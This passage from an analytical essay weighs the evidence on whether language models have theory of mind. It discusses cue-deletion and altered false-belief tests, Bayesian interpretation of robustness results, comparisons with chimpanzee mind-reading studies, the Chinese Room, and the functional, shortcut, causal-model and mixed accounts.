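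Which reading is right depends on whether the help lowers the load on memory or hints at an answer. Shortening a story lowers the load without favouring any answer, whereas stating that Anna recognises what is inside the container favours one answer. Researchers can tell the two kinds of help apart by giving the same help in a matched story with the opposite answer. Help that only lowers the load should raise accuracy on both stories, while a hint should raise it on one and lower it on the other. By this measure, the word "thinks" is mostly a hint. The Strange Stories have no matched versions with opposite answers, so the deletions in that experiment could have removed either kind of help.

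Researchers can also add hints by accident. Hu and colleagues note that children watching a puppet show choose what to attend to, whereas including a detail in a written story implies that it matters. If a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may suspect that Sam will have to rely on the label. One of the altered stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* describes a hard drive that holds audio files "yet, confusingly," is labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe the drive holds audio. But the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. A model that answers "video" may have been influenced too much by the writer's tone, rather than failing to account for the boss's instruction.

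### From robustness to inference

If, as in the earlier figures, a large drop in performance has a 90 per cent chance under a heuristic and a 60 per cent chance under error-prone inference, then the chances of no large drop are 10 and 40 per cent. Stable performance is therefore four times as likely under inference, and seeing it would take someone from even odds to 80 per cent confidence in inference. It looks like stronger evidence for inference than a large drop is for a heuristic.

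That is only because the example allowed for one kind of heuristic, which used the cues the researchers deleted. A model might instead rely on something they left in place, such as the plot or the wording of the question. The table adds this possibility, again with invented figures.

| Explanation | Confidence before the test | Chance of no large drop | Confidence after no large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
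| Heuristic that uses the deleted cues | 25% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Heuristic that uses something else | 25% | 40% | 30.8% |
| Error-prone inference | 50% | 40% | 61.5% |

Confidence in inference rises to about 62 per cent instead of 80. Inference is still twice as likely as the second heuristic, as it was before the test. All the probability it gained came from the heuristic that the deletions could expose.

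Some of the remaining heuristics have little to do with the wording of the test. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms, as Kosinski swapped the box and the basket, would reveal this heuristic. What Hu and colleagues call "training away" is harder to detect. A company keeps updating a model on the test items that researchers send it, so the model passes each new test soon after failing it, without any change in how it reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models whose parameters are public and fixed.

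Pang and colleagues worry more generally that training text contains the results of human reasoning about mental states, because the people who write it and rate a model's answers have a theory of mind. A model may be able to reproduce those results by recognising patterns. Pang and colleagues therefore want tests whose patterns differ radically from published ones, not just tests with new names and objects. They also suggest that wrongly inferring a false belief when a container is transparent would indicate explicit training on theory-of-mind tests. Explicit training could cause that error, but a model could also have learned it from ordinary stories.

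Kosinski argues that no simple pattern is likely to fit all eight versions of a story. He also points out that models' scores on the contents and transfer tasks correlated at .98, which suggests that one ability lies behind both. The correlation is weak support for this, because more than half of the eleven models solved no tasks of either type, and almost any skill that improves with model size would produce a similar figure.

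In 2020, the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two criteria for counting success on a task as theory of mind. As *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety on theory of mind* summarises them, the test-taker must attribute a mental state to someone else and keep it distinct from their own. On their analysis, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet both criteria. Naming an emotion from a photograph of someone's eyes does not, because lower-level recognition and categorisation may be enough.

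However, whether a simpler process is enough to pass a test depends on who is being tested. A task that meets the criteria for a four-year-old may not meet them for a language model, because the model has probably been trained on thousands of stories about people who look in the wrong place, far more than the child has encountered.

### Whether chimpanzees read minds or behaviour

Comparative psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. In experiments from around 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one and tended to go for food that the dominant animal couldn't see. The subordinate may have worked out what its rival had seen, or it may have followed a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal has been facing it".

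Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that experiments of this kind could not separate the two explanations. A chimpanzee can't directly observe that another animal sees something. It has to infer this from something observable, such as which way the animal is facing, and a rule linking that observation directly to the animal's likely behaviour would make the same prediction. A language model is in a similar position because it can learn what Sean saw only from the words of the story, and those words could also trigger such a rule.

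Cecilia Heyes proposed a possible solution, which Povinelli and Vonk took up. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that differ on the outside only in colour. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Because it has never watched anyone wearing these goggles, it has no existing rule about how wearers behave and has to draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing through them.

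Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a version of this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, some apes found that it was opaque, while others found that they could see through it. All the apes then watched a film in which someone was behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look towards where the person had last seen the object. A determined sceptic can still suggest that the apes used a rule, perhaps that whoever is behind that barrier doesn't react to what happens in front of it.

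Pang and colleagues' transparent-container test draws on the goggles test but is weaker. A text-only model has no experience of looking through anything, and its training text describes at length how people behave around glass.

Researchers still disagree about whether bonobos can represent another's ignorance. *Reply to Royka and Santos* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) defends work in which bonobos pointed to hidden food more often and more quickly when a human partner did not know where it was. Royka and Santos had objected that the bonobos might represent the partner's ignorance, or might represent only states like knowledge and respond when such a state is absent.

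Heyes has also argued that general processes of attention and memory can produce results that look like mind-reading, which she calls submentalizing. In one task, people see a room with dots on its walls and a figure facing some of them. They are slower to report how many dots they themselves can see when the figure faces a different number. Heyes and her co-workers found a similar delay when an arrow replaced the figure, so the delay may come from attending to a direction rather than working out what the figure sees.

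Researchers have used the same kind of control on language models. Getachew and Saparov replaced people with objects, and Steele and colleagues found that a model uses the same internal process to separate a belief from reality as it does to separate a painting from reality. Such results show that a process is general, but not that the model fails to represent beliefs, because people might also use a general process to separate beliefs from reality.

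In 2015 the philosopher Marta Halina replied that Povinelli and Vonk's problem arises for any theory that links observations through something unobservable, not only for theories about animal minds. One could replace any such theory with a long list of direct links between the observations. Physicists could drop electrons and keep only a list of instrument readings, but they don't, because the theory of electrons predicts readings that nobody had thought to list. On this argument, psychologists can get evidence of mind-reading by testing the plausible rules and seeing which account predicts new results, without first excluding every conceivable rule.

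Psychologists can often dismiss a complicated rule as the explanation for a chimpanzee's behavior because the animal had no opportunity to learn it. A language model trained on trillions of words could have learned many such rules, so this explanation is more plausible for a model. However, researchers can rerun a model on thousands of variants of a test, change its activations and, for OLMo 2, search its training data, none of which was possible with the chimpanzees.

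If no behavioural test can exclude every rule, the same doubt seems to apply to people, whose minds we also know only through what they do. Kosinski quotes Alan Turing's remark that we avoid endless argument about this by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) ask critics to hold people and models to the same standard. They note that people are also prone to fallacies and illusions, and often rely on memory in tasks meant to measure reasoning.

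In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman points out that people judge minds by more than behaviour. This justifies testing models more strictly than children, though not with a test that nothing could pass.

### Matching people's answers or their computation

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models arises because researchers don't distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them the same way. They observe that most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims against it concern the computation, so both can be correct.

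A stronger claim is that the shared computation is like a theory. On this account, people have a model of how mental states cause actions, and they use it in reverse to infer a mental state from an action.

Hu and colleagues think evaluations should focus on the computation behind mental-state reasoning, but they acknowledge that researchers haven't settled what that computation is in people. People might use a theory, simulate what they would do in the other person's place, or infer mental states fairly directly from what they observe, without a theory. If the last account is right, some of what researchers call heuristics in language models could resemble what people do.

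Researchers who look inside a model still have to decide which internal features would count as theory of mind. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for the variables in psychologists' own models, such as beliefs, desires and goals. The interventions on Llama, Qwen and Mistral dealt with beliefs, which leaves open whether those models also combine beliefs with desires to predict actions.

### The functional view

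PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025) quotes Kosinski as arguing that people's language reflects their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a program that predicts language must model those processes too. Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the story of John and the cat one sentence at a time. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 almost always predicted that he would look for it there, even after Mark moved it to the box. Its answers about where the cat really was changed to the box after the move. GPT-4 therefore distinguished where John would look from where the cat was, but it could have made the same predictions about John by following a rule of naming the place where he put the cat.

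The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand language either. Kosinski agrees that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but compares the room to a single neuron rather than a whole network. If every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a tiny room whose operator reproduced exactly what that neuron did, the replica would behave just as the speaker had. Kosinski would credit the replica with understanding and theory of mind, even though none of the operators understands Chinese.

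Theory of mind must then appear somewhere between one such neuron and the complete replica. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point. The thought experiment supports the possibility of theory of mind in a machine, which Ullman also accepts. But it cannot show whether success on false-belief stories marks the point where theory of mind appears.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 reached adult level overall on questions about nested mental states and did better than adults at the sixth level of nesting. High scores on harder questions like these strengthen the functional case, which concerns what a model can do. But doing better than people where they struggle is also a sign that the model works differently from them.

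Kosinski warns against reading too much into failures. A model may fail a story about a transparent box because it misunderstands transparency, much as underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was. Kosinski also argues that no study can prove that models lack theory of mind, just as no number of white swans can prove that there are no black ones. That is strictly true, but a study can still show that a model nearly always fails under particular conditions. If successes counted as evidence and failures did not, no result could count against the functional view.

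A functional account is most persuasive when a model shows a range of behaviour. A model that answers questions about beliefs, predicts actions, explains jokes and plans what others will come to believe gives much better evidence than one that only answers questions about beliefs. A functional account also has to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at answering questions about false beliefs but often failed to create such beliefs.

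### The shortcut view

Ullman and Shapira and colleagues start from scepticism, partly because people see minds so readily. Users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, for example, thought a very simple program understood them. Ullman therefore argues that the two possibilities should not be treated as equally likely at the start. In the invented example, someone who is initially 10 per cent confident in inference and sees a result four times as likely under inference should end up about 31 per cent confident, not the 80 per cent they would reach from a starting point of 50.

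A sceptic can also explain why a short test works for people and not for models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that people's scores on false-belief tests are stable and correlate with abilities such as detecting lies and avoiding faux pas. A psychologist can therefore infer something about a person's wider abilities from their answers to a few stories. Researchers would have to establish the same connections for language models before drawing the same conclusion.

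A model's average score can hide poor performance on false-belief questions. GPT-3.5 correctly answered about 70 per cent of the ToMi questions that Shapira and colleagues gave it, but only 46 per cent of those about false beliefs. They suggest judging a model by its worst category, or giving it credit for a hard question only if it also answers a matching easy one correctly. They add that nobody can test whether theory of mind emerged by itself without seeing the model's training data. This remains a strong objection to claims that it emerged in closed models like GPT-4.

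The shortcut view was easier to defend in 2023, when models failed most of the altered stories. Sceptics who, like Ullman, would still doubt a model that passed them all need to specify what process for producing the answers would satisfy them. Hussain and colleagues criticise those who dismiss a model as "just" a next-token predictor without naming the capacity it lacks. By the same logic, they write, people would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for reproduction. They exempt research that identifies particular deficits, as the altered stories do, but their criticism would apply to someone who kept attributing every success to a shortcut without proposing one that could have produced it.

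### Theory of mind as a causal model

Muchovej and colleagues take the word "theory" literally, requiring a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. The model must combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply to new settings, and give predictions that agree with its explanations.

A model's theory of mind can be consistent without being accurate or resembling the human one, which differs between children and adults and to some extent between cultures. Suppose someone believes that the later film at a festival is a romance and goes to see it. A model might infer, oddly, that this person likes action films. It would still be consistent if it also predicted that an action fan who believed the later film was a romance would choose that film.

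This view therefore depends less on cue deletion than the others do. A model could keep its accuracy on every reduced story and still give contradictory answers, or it could lose accuracy and remain consistent. The definition also has a strong practical reason behind it, because if a system used one causal model everywhere, we could have more confidence in its judgments about situations far from anything in its training.

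The definition is a problem because it assumes a particular account of how human theory of mind works. If people simulate others or go directly from observation to mental state, they may not have a single causal model either. Without human answers, we can't tell how close people come to the near-perfect agreement that Muchovej and colleagues expected. GPT-4o's inferences also carried over far better for beliefs than for desires, which suggests that abstraction is a matter of degree.

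### Learned patterns alongside reasoning

Whereas the first two views tend to treat heuristics and inference as rivals, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that they can operate together. The researchers do not conclude from the opposite effects of "thinks" on false and true belief that the models had no theory of mind. The verb and the familiar story pattern may sometimes help mental-state reasoning and sometimes interfere with it.

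A simple equation makes this idea more precise. Let T be 1 if the last sentence contains "thinks" and 0 if it contains an action verb. Let U be 1 if the character is unaware of the move and 0 if the character saw it. Then

log odds of naming the starting location = a + bT + cU + dTU.

Here b is the effect of "thinks" when the character saw the move, c is the effect of the character's ignorance when the sentence has an action verb, and d is how much "thinks" changes the effect of ignorance. A model that responded only to the verb would have a c and d of zero, and a reader unaffected by the verb would have a b and d of zero.

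Kouwenhoven and colleagues' scores for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model give b as about 3.6 and c as about 2.3, so the verb had a larger effect than what the character had seen. For the 32-billion model, b is about 1.7 and c is about 2.7. Both models responded to both kinds of information, as the mixed view would predict, but what the character had seen mattered relatively more in the larger model.

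A model could get a positive c by linking "watches" and "away" to the two locations, so a positive c does not prove inference. The mixed view needs to predict when c will stay positive, for example when the reader has to work out from a closed door that Sean saw nothing. Without such a prediction, it fits almost any combination of scores.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues require a model to do equally well on true and false belief, which is hard to reconcile with their own argument. Adults do not quite meet this requirement on the same passages. If the verb can interfere with adults' reasoning without showing that they lack it, uneven scores alone cannot show that a model lacks it.
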